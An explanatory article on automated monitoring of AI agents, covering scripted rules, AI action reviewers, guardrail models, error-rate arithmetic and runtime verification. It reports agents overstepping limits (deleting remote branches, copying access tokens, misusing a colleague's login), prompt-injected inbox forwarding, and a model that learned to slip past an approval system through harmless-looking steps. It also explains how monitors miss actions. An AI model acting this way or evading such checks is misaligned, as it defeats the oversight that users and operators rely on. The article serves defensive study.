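# Automated monitoring of AI agents: scripted checks, AI monitors and guardrail models

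## What automated monitors of AI agents do

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands, editing files, fetching web pages and sending messages. Software carries out an agent's output, whereas a person reads a chatbot's output and decides what to do with it. *How are AI Agents used?*, a study of 177,436 agent tools by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists sending email, browsing, running code and making payments among the things agents now do, "often with minimal human oversight". Automated monitoring uses software to check agents' actions, either before they run or from the record afterwards.

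Companies give this job to software mostly because agents can take more actions than people could feasibly read. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to read each one, the reading takes about 5,600 hours, or some 700 eight-hour shifts, every day. A million actions a day is a realistic figure. The technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had monitored tens of millions of its own internal coding sessions in five months. Taking a low estimate of 20 million, that is more than 130,000 sessions a day, and an average of eight actions per session would bring the daily total to over a million.

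Asking users to approve each action divides the reading among them but doesn't reduce the total, and users of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of such requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Reading only the actions that matter would be feasible if something could pick them out. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude model classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a million actions would include about 8,000 that appear irreversible, which six people could read in a working day. Finding them is harder, and is one of the main purposes of monitors.

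### One session, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project's code, where a programmer can work without disturbing everyone else. Local branches are on the programmer's own machine, and remote branches are on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

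In any agent session, the model receives an instruction, reasons, usually in text, about what to do next, and proposes an action. The surrounding software runs the action and adds the result (here, a list of branch names) to the text that the model works from. The model then reasons again, and the process repeats until it finishes the task or somebody stops it.

A check can run at several points in the agent's loop. It can scan the text the agent reads, such as files, web pages and command output, for planted instructions. A check on proposed actions would hold the delete command until it returned a verdict. A check on the command's result would come too late to save the branches, but it could record which ones were deleted and warn the agent before its next step. A check can also review the full transcript after the session ends. Claude Code has named points for some of these checks, where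 a programmer can attach a script. Anthropic's documentation lists one for when the user submits a prompt, one before a tool call and one after it.

Agents also delegate parts of a task to other agents, and Anthropic runs a check when the task is delegated and another when the results come back. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user's request, so a deletion that no user asked for would look authorised in its session. The deletion is easier to recognise as the first agent's own idea when the instruction is sent. Anthropic checks the results because the second agent may have read something malicious while working.

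*ToolSafe* (2026), a paper on judging single tool calls, writes the check on a proposed action as a function, *y* = *f*(*a*, *H*, *u*, *T*). Here *a* is the proposed action, *H* the history of earlier actions and their results, *u* the user's request, *T* the descriptions of the available tools, and *y* the verdict. The function leaves out the result of *a* because the action has not run yet. The checker therefore has to judge a deletion, for example, from the command and what led up to it, while a checker that reads the finished transcript can also use every action's result.

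### Three checkers and the same deletion

A scripted check is a fixed rule in ordinary code, which gives the same answer to the same input. In Claude Code, a team can write rules that deny a command, ask a person about it or allow it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software tries them in that order and stops at the first match. A deny rule for the command that deletes a remote branch would have stopped the deletion, but it would also block a deletion the user asked for, because the rule compares text and takes no account of what anyone wanted. Similarly, an example script in Anthropic's guide refuses any command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. In the demonstration, the script blocks the deletion of a temporary build folder, which would probably be harmless. Rules can also let an agent act without approval. OpenAI (2026) lets its coding agent,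 Codex, view and list proposed code changes this way because those commands only read.

An AI monitor is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to judge another agent's work. A monitor that approves or denies actions before they run is an action reviewer, and both Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review use one. The reviewer compares the command with what the user said. Anthropic says its reviewer would block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user might have meant local branches. If the user had named the remote branches and asked for their removal, the same command would have been fine. The code editor Cursor also has an action reviewer, and Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that one command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another. Their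 reviewer can open files before it decides, because the safety of a command that runs a script depends on what the script does.

A guardrail model is a model, usually small, trained specifically to classify content or actions as safe or unsafe. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team built it from Qwen3-4B, a small general model with downloadable weights. Given the user's request, the tool descriptions, the history and the proposed deletion, it would return a verdict of safe or unsafe and report whether the session contains a source of risk and, if so, what type. These outputs are separate because an agent can encounter a risk and handle it properly.

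To train such a model, Zheng and colleagues generated groups of sessions that are identical up to one risky step. In one version the agent takes the unsafe action, in another it declines, and in a third it recognises the risk and finishes the task in a safer way. They added harmless sessions with the same tools so that the model would not learn to treat the tools themselves as dangerous. For the branch example, these would include many harmless deletions.

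AI monitors and guardrail models differ more in method than in size. Cursor's reviewer is also a small model, but it counts as an AI monitor because it follows a written policy, which its developers can revise in an afternoon. Changing what a guardrail model flags generally requires more training on new examples.

### Before the action or after it

Live monitoring happens before or while an action runs, so it can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for it. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a paper on a guardrail system, notes that a long task can involve dozens or even hundreds of sequential tool calls, and that checking each one adds up to a noticeable delay. After-the-fact monitoring, which companies often call offline monitoring, reviews transcripts once the actions are over. It doesn't delay the agent, so the review can be slower and more thorough. It cannot stop an agent from deleting a code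 branch, but it can alert the team while a colleague still has a copy.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, says that checks before execution decide whether a tool call should proceed, while checks after execution support debugging, audit and recovery. OpenAI uses an AI model for checks after execution. When its security software raises an alert about Codex, the model reads the agent's logs, from the original request through the approvals to the results, and helps the security team separate expected behaviour and benign mistakes from cases that need escalation.

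How a monitor responds to an alarm is a separate choice. The mildest response is to log the action, and Anthropic's documentation suggests a script that records every file change in an audit trail. A monitor can also warn the agent, for example by adding a note to its context that a web page looks like an attempt to hijack it. It can block the action, ask a person to decide, or end the session. Products combine these responses. When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why, so that the agent can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

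A block does not always interrupt the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which the reviewer denied seven. The agent continued by a safer path in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

### Four ways to arrive at a dangerous action

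Anthropic names four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, and the branch deletion could come from any of them.

The first is overeagerness, in which the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which introduces a test for this, calls it a risk of authorisation rather than capability, because the agent can complete the task and still do damage. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cite a case OpenAI reported in which its GPT-5.6 Sol model copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. The agent's reasoning need not look hostile, so a monitor needs the user's own words to compare the request with what the agent did.

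How often this happens depends heavily on the situation, so a rate from one kind of work is a poor guide to another. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a second model continue it towards a tempting situation. They tested three agents in three situations, for 900 runs in all. When the agent's own login failed and a colleague's lay in a nearby file, the agent misused the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. Across all three situations, the rates ran from 1% to 94%.

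The second source is honest mistakes, such as when the agent takes a shared branch for its own or a live database for a test copy. Its reasoning will look sensible but rest on a false belief, so the monitor needs facts from outside the conversation. Anthropic now gives its reviewer the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a file or web page, and the agent follows them. The evidence is in what the agent read just before it changed course. A monitor that receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands can still detect that a deletion doesn't fit anything the user asked for, but it cannot identify where the instruction came from.

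The last source is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. This source might also leave the least evidence. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, since such a model's requests may look benign. They recommend using other methods alongside the reviewer, including monitoring the model's written reasoning.

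### Counting a monitor's errors

Four measures describe how well a monitor does. The invented counts below are for an agent that takes 10,000 actions, 50 of them dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raised an alarm | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| Monitor let the action through | 10 | 7,880 | 7,890 |
| Monitor never saw the action | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |
| All actions | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

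The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags or blocks, here 80 of 7,960, or 1%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, here 10 of 40, or 25%. Many papers instead report recall, the share of dangerous actions that the monitor catches, here 75%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 30 of 110, or 27%. A monitor that flags only 1% of harmless actions can therefore still produce mostly false alarms, because harmless actions are so common. Accuracy is a poor guide to this problem, since this monitor classified 98.9% of actions correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would have scored 99.5%.

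Coverage is the share of an agent's actions that the monitor receives. Developers usually calculate the miss rate only over those actions. Suppose a monitor with 80% coverage receives 40 of an agent's 50 dangerous actions and fails to flag 10 of them. Its miss rate is 25% by the usual calculation, but 40% if the ten dangerous actions it never received also count as missed.

A monitor's coverage depends on where it is placed. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a system for measuring this coverage, lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and compares eight arrangements of controls. A checkpoint between the agent and its tools can read the full content of each request that passes through it, but nothing else. A monitor in the core of the operating system observes nearly every action, but its records omit the content of what the agent sent and include activity from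 unrelated programs.

Low coverage can be deliberate. In the OpenAI snapshot, 720 of the 10,000 actions, or 7.2%, went to the reviewer. The other 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that by default blocks the agent's network access and lets it write only to folders chosen in advance.

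## What can be calculated about errors, cost and delay

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

A monitor's precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of actions that are dangerous. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 1 in 1,000 of them dangerous, and a monitor that checks them all has a 5% false positive rate and a 5% miss rate. On average, it catches 9.5 of the 10 dangerous actions and flags 499.5 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the resulting alarms, about 509 in total, are for dangerous actions.

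In general, precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*), where *π* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. When *π* is small, *f* matters far more than *r*. Perfect recall would raise the example monitor's precision only from 1.87% to 1.96%, whereas halving its false positive rate would nearly double it, to 3.7%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about the base rate, which is 0.1% in the example.

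*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the base-rate argument to software that detects break-ins to computer systems. Axelsson imagined a small office whose machines log a million records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, only two thirds of its alarms would be real at a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 records. At one per 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off.

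Tests of agent monitors usually hide this problem because they contain so many dangerous cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their detectors ranked a random hijacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one. The kind of harmless session mattered about as much as the base rate. Precision was 11.7% against ordinary sessions and 3.9% against ones designed to be hard to tell from attacks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar drop for a detector of failed agent runs. Its precision was above 95% on a test set where 87% of runs failed, but would be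 25% if 5% failed and 6% if 1% did.

A high base rate of rogue agents in a test can also make a good monitor look better than it would be elsewhere. In *StepShield* (2026), an AI judge caught 95.4% of rogue agents with a 5.6% false positive rate. Because 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, 60% of its alarms were real. If 1 in 1,000 cases were rogue, the same error rates would mean that 1.7% of alarms were real.

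A monitor with low precision can still be useful. Someone who reads only the 509 alarms sees, on average, 9.5 of the 10 dangerous actions. At 20 seconds each, the alarms take under three hours to read, while all 10,000 actions would take 56. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that in practice review capacity, rather than a target precision, sets the false positive rate. In this example, a team that can review 2% of actions needs a false positive rate of about 1.9%. Some monitors can't be tuned to a rate that low. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 3% of harmless actions, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least those.

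### Adding a second check

One remedy is to pass the alarms to a more careful second check. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the real alarms and clears 95% of the false ones. About 34 alarms remain, 8.6 of them real, so precision rises from 2% to about 25%. But a dangerous action is now caught only if both checks flag it, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The combined miss rate is 14.5%, almost three times the monitor's own 5%.

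The follow-up check costs little to run because it handles only 509 of the 10,000 actions. It would double the total cost only if it cost nearly twenty times as much per action as the monitor.

A second check may clear fewer than 95% of the false alarms, because these harmless actions already looked dangerous to the first. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of hard harmless ones. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested pairs of detectors on episodes in which one AI agent pressed another, for up to 20 rounds, to reveal a secret such as an access token. The main detector was a small classifier applied to the second agent's internal activity. It caught 10 of 38 leaking episodes when its threshold was set to halt at most 5% of the episodes in which the agent kept the secret. Requiring a second detector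 to agree, under the same limit on wrongful halts, caught 9 at best. Both detectors used the same input, and Raghav recommends a follow-up reviewer with different information, such as a person or a check on the drafted reply.

Designers can let either of two monitors block an action on its own. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they miss the same actions, together they still miss 10%, and the second monitor catches nothing extra. Between these cases, the joint miss rate is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*), where *m* is each monitor's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. A second monitor can also increase false positives. Two monitors that each flag 5% of harmless actions would together flag 9.75% if their errors were independent.

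Evidence from other tasks suggests that language models' errors are not independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If monitors' misses were that strongly correlated, two monitors would both miss about 8% of cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. A second copy of the same model is therefore probably a poor choice of second monitor.

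A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which suggests that blocking an action when any monitor raises an alarm might catch more harmful actions than voting. But this rule would also block many harmless actions. If 15 independent monitors each had a 5% false positive rate, together they would flag 54% of harmless actions.

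### When a block is worth its cost

Whether to block depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *c* the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless action, and *L* the loss from letting a harmful one through. Blocking costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average and allowing costs *pL*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

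If a missed harm is ten times as bad as a wrongful block, blocking is the better choice when the probability of harm is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it is a thousand times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version and points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

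When the monitor in the running example raises an alarm, the chance of harm is 1.9%. That is too low to justify a block at the 9% threshold but well above the 0.1% threshold. The table gives the total cost of four policies over the 10,000 actions, with *c* set to 1.

| Policy | Wrongful blocks | Missed harms | Cost if *L* = 10 | Cost if *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
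| Block on every alarm | 499.5 | 0.5 | 504.5 | 999.5 |
| Block only if the follow-up check agrees | 25 | 1.45 | 39.5 | 1,475 |
| Block everything | 9,990 | 0 | 9,990 | 9,990 |

Whether this pair of checks suits an action depends on how severe the possible harms are. When harms are fairly mild, blocking on every alarm does five times as much damage as having no monitor, and adding the follow-up check makes the monitor worth using. When harms are severe, the follow-up check makes things worse, because it avoids about 475 wrongful blocks but lets through almost one extra harm, which does as much damage as 950 wrongful blocks.

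In practice *c* is hard to estimate because it includes lost trust. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer at OpenAI that should raise a finding only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of verifying it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. They chose to let it find fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool.

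Asking a person takes their time whether or not the action was harmful, which changes the formula slightly. If that time has cost *a* and the person always decides correctly, asking is worthwhile when *p* > *a*/*L*. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives this rule and tests whether language models follow it. The researchers told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked them either to act on it or to hand the decision to a person. One model acted more often than not once the stated accuracy reached 53%, while others still mostly handed the decision over at accuracies above 90%. If an error costs four times as much as a handover, a model should act only when accuracy is above 75%. Stating these costs in the prompt raised the share of correct decisions by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, only from 62% to 64%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 79%.

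### Keeping the estimate apart from the costs

The blocking rule needs a probability that is accurate where the monitor runs. A model calibrated on a test set where half the actions are dangerous will overstate the risk where few are. Elkan gives a correction for cases where only the base rate has changed. In odds form, it multiplies the model's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that model's reported 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes odds of 9 to 999, or about 0.9%.

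A model's estimate of the chance that code is bad can change when the model is told how costly each kind of error is. An organisation that becomes more worried about bad code should lower its blocking threshold, but the chance that a given piece of code is bad stays the same. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested whether AI code reviewers keep their estimates independent of the costs. They took 360 programming issues and, for each, one proposed code change that had passed its automated tests and one that had failed. Four AI reviewers estimated each change's chance of failure and chose to accept or reject it, giving 15,792 responses across several variants of the prompt. In the main comparison, the code and the evidence stayed fixed, and the prompt either gave both errors equal costs or made accepting a bad change ten times as costly as rejecting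 a good one.

The reported probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of that is ordinary variation between runs. Subtracting it left 2 to 7 points, which could be chance for one of the four reviewers. Three reviewers gave lower risk estimates on average when the prompt described bad code as more costly, although caution would call for higher ones. One of them, Mistral-medium-3.5, often gave the threshold in the prompt as its probability.

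The reviewers' decisions also got worse under the ten-to-one costs. They cost between 1.4 and 3.7 units per issue, while rejecting everything would have cost 1. Kudum and colleagues then used ordinary code to apply the same 9% threshold to the probabilities the reviewers gave under equal costs. This reduced the cost to between 1.00 and 1.13, so most of the excess loss came from showing the reviewers the high costs while asking for an estimate.

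This still didn't beat rejecting everything. The team also built a pipeline in which the reviewer never learns the costs, a second model adds its own risk score, and code applies the threshold. It accepted 58% to 68% of changes at equal costs and none at ten to one. The test was designed so that half of the changes were bad, which meant a change needed evidence favouring a pass by more than ten to one before its risk fell below 9%. The models' scores didn't provide evidence that strong. The experiment also changed the stated costs and the printed threshold together, so it cannot show which of them affected the estimates. Separating the steps still seems a sensible default for monitors, since a team can then change the threshold without wondering whether the probabilities still mean the same thing.

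### False blocks over a whole session

A small false positive rate per action can produce a high chance of a false block over a session. At 0.5% per action, the chance of at least one false block in 200 actions is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a rate of about 0.026% per action, or one in 3,900.

This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but in practice they tend to cluster. In Raghav's experiment, episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 model calls. At a nominal 5% false positive rate per call, 69% of these episodes would have at least one alarm if alarms were independent, but only 59% did. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes more generally that the rate per action does not determine the rate per task, so a developer has to measure the rate per task directly.

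The difference between measuring per call and per episode matters most when an alarm stops the agent. Raghav's detector caught 82% of leaking calls at the threshold set per call. With the threshold raised until only about one in twenty harmless episodes set off an alarm, it caught 26% of leaking episodes. A detector that works well for choosing calls to review could therefore be a poor basis for shutting an agent down.

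*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold from whole sequences instead. The method takes *n* labelled safe sequences, measures the share *R* that would trigger at least one alarm at a given threshold, and chooses the most sensitive threshold for which (*nR* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no higher than the target. This controls the average false alarm rate if future sequences resemble the labelled ones. Even with no false alarms, the formula requires at least 19 safe sequences for a 5% target and 999 for a 0.1% target. The experiments used mathematical reasoning and conversations rather than agents with tools, but the method can be applied to any monitor that produces a score.

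### Waiting for a check, and checking too late

A live reviewer that takes two seconds per action adds nearly seven minutes to a session of 200 actions. If a sandbox handles most actions and only 7.2% go to the reviewer, as in OpenAI's snapshot, the added time falls to about half a minute.

A live monitor may reread the history before each verdict, so the amount it reads can grow faster than the session does. If each of 200 actions adds 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the record, a monitor that rereads everything each time processes about 10 million tokens. A single review at the end processes 100,000. Storing earlier computation or trimming the history reduces the gap. Checking can still take little computation compared with the work itself. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's code reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens used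 to write the code.

How much harm a late alarm can prevent depends on how the harm unfolds. If an agent is leaking 1,000 customer records an hour, an alarm after half an hour limits the loss to 500. If it has changed a setting that the team can restore, the loss is the repair plus whatever went wrong in the meantime. But a payment that nobody can recall does all its damage at once, so an alarm afterwards can only prevent a repeat, whether it comes a minute later or the next day.

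IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's after-the-fact system reviews its internal coding agents' interactions within 30 minutes of completion. The relevant delay starts at the harmful action, so it can be much longer. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of a six-hour interaction, the harm could continue for almost six and a half hours before the system reviewed it.

Monitors that watch a session as it runs can also raise an alarm late. Recall doesn't measure this delay, because a detection at the last step counts the same as one at the first. Schirmer and colleagues therefore measured how much of a sequence had passed before a correct alarm. In mathematical problems, their simple threshold monitors flagged wrong solutions about halfway through.

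A team can sometimes delay the point at which harm becomes irreversible instead of speeding up the monitor. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a coding agent that its operators plan to shut down if they catch it scheming, but whose code could reach a product before they catch it. The paper proposes holding all of the agent's code until the code passes review, so that a slow review delays the release but doesn't let the harm through. If the operators find a problem later, they trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state, remove it from every build and check it again. A waiting period before permanent deletion would similarly protect files.

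### Unknown base rates and agents that respond

Nobody knows the true base rate of dangerous actions for most agents, and it cannot be reliably estimated from the number of alarms. In the running example the monitor raises about 509 alarms. It would raise about 500 if no action were dangerous, and chance alone moves that count by more than 20 in either direction. Checking a random sample by hand works better but takes a lot of labour. If a team labelled 10,000 actions and found 10 dangerous ones, it could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 5 and 18 in 10,000. Axelsson called the probabilities in his own example subjective.

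A monitor's error rates can also change when the agent uses unfamiliar tools. Abbasi and colleagues imitated this by hiding the names of the tools from one detector, and its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold. A company that connects its agent to new software may therefore need to measure its monitor's error rates again.

The calculations are least reliable when the agent's behaviour depends on the monitor. A 5% miss rate applies to a single attempt at a dangerous action. If an agent tries again after each block, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% within three attempts and 40% within ten. This is a reason to stop a session after a few blocks, as Claude Code's auto mode does. An agent that learns from the blocks could succeed more often. OpenAI reported that a model built for long tasks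 could learn what an approval system failed to catch and get around it through steps that each looked acceptable on their own. The company paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt its safeguards to judge whole sequences of actions.

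## Scripted checks: formal analysis and replayed transcripts

The simplest scripted check is an allowlist, which names the only actions an agent may take. A blocklist names forbidden actions and allows the rest. The difference matters most when a developer forgets to list an action. An allowlist then blocks harmless work, and somebody will probably complain, while a blocklist lets a dangerous action through, possibly without anyone noticing.

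An action's name is often not enough to determine whether the action is acceptable, so a rule can also test its arguments, the values the agent supplies with it, such as an email address, a file path or an amount of money. For example, an argument pattern might permit emails only to addresses at the company's own domain. Coding products use similar allow-rules to let agents run familiar commands without asking.

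### Rule languages

Developers can write such tests in any programming language, but a dedicated rule language makes them shorter and easier to review. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, build each rule from a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, the predicate is a condition to test, and the enforcement is the response. One of their rules covers bank transfers:

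```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the agent has to ask the user before it sends money to anyone outside the family. Other responses stop the agent, run a substitute action or make the model reconsider.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on an agent that controls a household robot and on one that writes and runs code. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it completed none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. Excluding two categories in which the coding agent never wrote the flaw it was asked for, the rules flagged about 91% of the programs it tried to run after a risky instruction. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. The results show that rules can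 express known dangers, but not how well rules catch new ones, because the researchers wrote these rules with the tested risks in mind.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is based on the principle of least privilege, which says an agent should have only the permissions its task needs. A Progent policy lists "allow" and "forbid" rules about tools and their arguments. The software checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any action that matches neither.

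In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list. The agent has to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy lets the agent read the 20 most recent emails and post to that one Slack account, but no rule lets it send email. The software therefore blocks the forwarding, and the agent still posts the summary. This works even if nothing recognises the planted text as an attack. The policy wouldn't help if the attacker wanted something the task already permits, such as getting a shopping agent to favour one of several suitable products.

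### Rules that remember the session

A rule about single actions can miss harm that arises from a sequence. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a supplier the public price list and then a short brief, and the company keeps its secrets in a folder called `/confidential`. Here are two rules against leaking them, the second of which uses a one-word memory:

```
SINGLE-ACTION RULE
before an external upload of a file:
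    block if the file is in /confidential

HISTORY RULE
at the start of the session:
    exposed = no
after reading a file in /confidential:
    exposed = yes
before any external upload:
    block if exposed = yes
```

The table applies both rules to an invented five-step transcript.

| Step | Action | Single-action rule | `exposed` | History rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `/public/prices.csv` | Allow | no | Allow |
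| 2 | Upload `/public/prices.csv` to the supplier | Allow | no | Allow |
| 3 | Read `/confidential/margins.csv` | Allow | yes | Allow |
| 4 | Write `/public/brief.txt` | Allow | yes | Allow |
| 5 | Upload `/public/brief.txt` to the supplier | Allow | yes | Block |

At step 5 the agent uploads a file from the public folder, just as it did at step 2, so the single-action rule treats both uploads the same. A stricter rule that blocked every external upload would stop step 5, but also step 2, which the user asked for. The history rule distinguishes the two uploads by what happened between them. It is still crude, since it would block the brief even if the agent had used only public prices in it. Tracking which information went into the brief would be more precise, but is difficult because a language model can draw on anything it has read.

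In temporal logic, which adds terms for time to ordinary logic, the history rule is □(*upload* → ¬◆*read*). This means that at every point (□), if the agent uploads something externally, it has not read a confidential file at any earlier point (¬◆).

Data protection law contains many rules of this form. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, turned four principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation into rules for an agent's session. Two of these rules depend directly on what happened earlier: an agent may not use personal data for marketing before the person has consented, and may not disclose someone's data after that person has asked for its erasure. The researchers tested four agents, for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank, with 400 attack dialogues each. They set the agents up to comply with every request, so only the monitor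 could stop an attack.

For comparison, they ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for personal data in individual messages and tool calls. It let through nearly all the consent violations because it keeps no record of whether anyone consented. When the monitor had accurate information about each action, the history rules blocked every violation without blocking any harmless dialogue.

### What a monitor can enforce

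Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks running programs against formal rules, describes precisely what such rules can achieve. A monitor can check only the run so far, so it can enforce a rule only if every violation shows in a finite stretch of a run. The upload rule meets this condition because once an agent has read a confidential file and then uploaded something, nothing it does later undoes the violation. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, and the stretch that breaks it a bad prefix.

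"The agent eventually deletes its copy of the customer data" is not a safety property, because no matter how long the copy has existed, the agent might still delete it. With a deadline of, say, an hour, it becomes one, because the agent has broken the rule if the copy still exists after that time. Other requirements involve comparing several runs, so a monitor can't check them from a single transcript. An example is the requirement that an agent would give the same advice whatever the customer's nationality.

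Preventing a violation takes more than detecting it. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that a check will prevent every violation under four conditions:

- Every action that has an effect passes through the check.
- The check handles actions one at a time, so that its record of the past is up to date.
- It rejects every action that would complete a violation.
- A rejection, or a failure of the check itself, really does stop the action.

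An agent that works in parallel could break the second condition by starting an upload while the check is still recording a confidential read.

The wording of a rule also matters. If a monitor enforces "the agent has never requested an unapproved repair", the first such request breaks the rule permanently, even if the monitor blocks it, so the monitor will reject every later request. Ferrando recommends checking whether the current request is acceptable given what has actually happened.

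A monitor also needs enough information, because no rule can judge two histories correctly if they look identical to the monitor but require different verdicts. Ferrando demonstrated this with an agent that needed approval before sending a report on an incident. The system handled all eight requests correctly when the incidents were labelled. Without the labels, it released a report on one incident after approval for another. When the monitor received the reports but not the approvals, it blocked both of the legitimate reports.

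Combining different kinds of rules can catch unsafe actions that one kind alone would miss. Ferrando combined a temporal-logic monitor, which checked for recent approvals and backups, with ordinary code that checked where a report was going and what it contained. In seven scripted sequences containing 34 actions, six of them unsafe, each monitor alone let two unsafe actions through. Together they stopped all six and blocked no safe actions. Ferrando designed the sequences to need both monitors, so the result is evidence that the two can work together, but it doesn't estimate how many errors they would make in practice.

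Some monitors try to act before a bad prefix is complete. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes one such monitor, Pro2Guard, from the team behind AgentSpec. Pro2Guard models an agent's behaviour as a chain of states with a probability for each move between them, and intervenes when the estimated chance of reaching an unsafe state is too high. This gives an earlier warning than waiting for a definite violation, but the prediction can be wrong.

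### Replaying recorded attacks

Researchers can test rules with little effort by applying them to existing transcripts. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues did this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), using two public collections. AgentDojo contains office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions meant to redirect the agent. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking steps leads to a harmful one. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one class of risky action: destroying data, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings.

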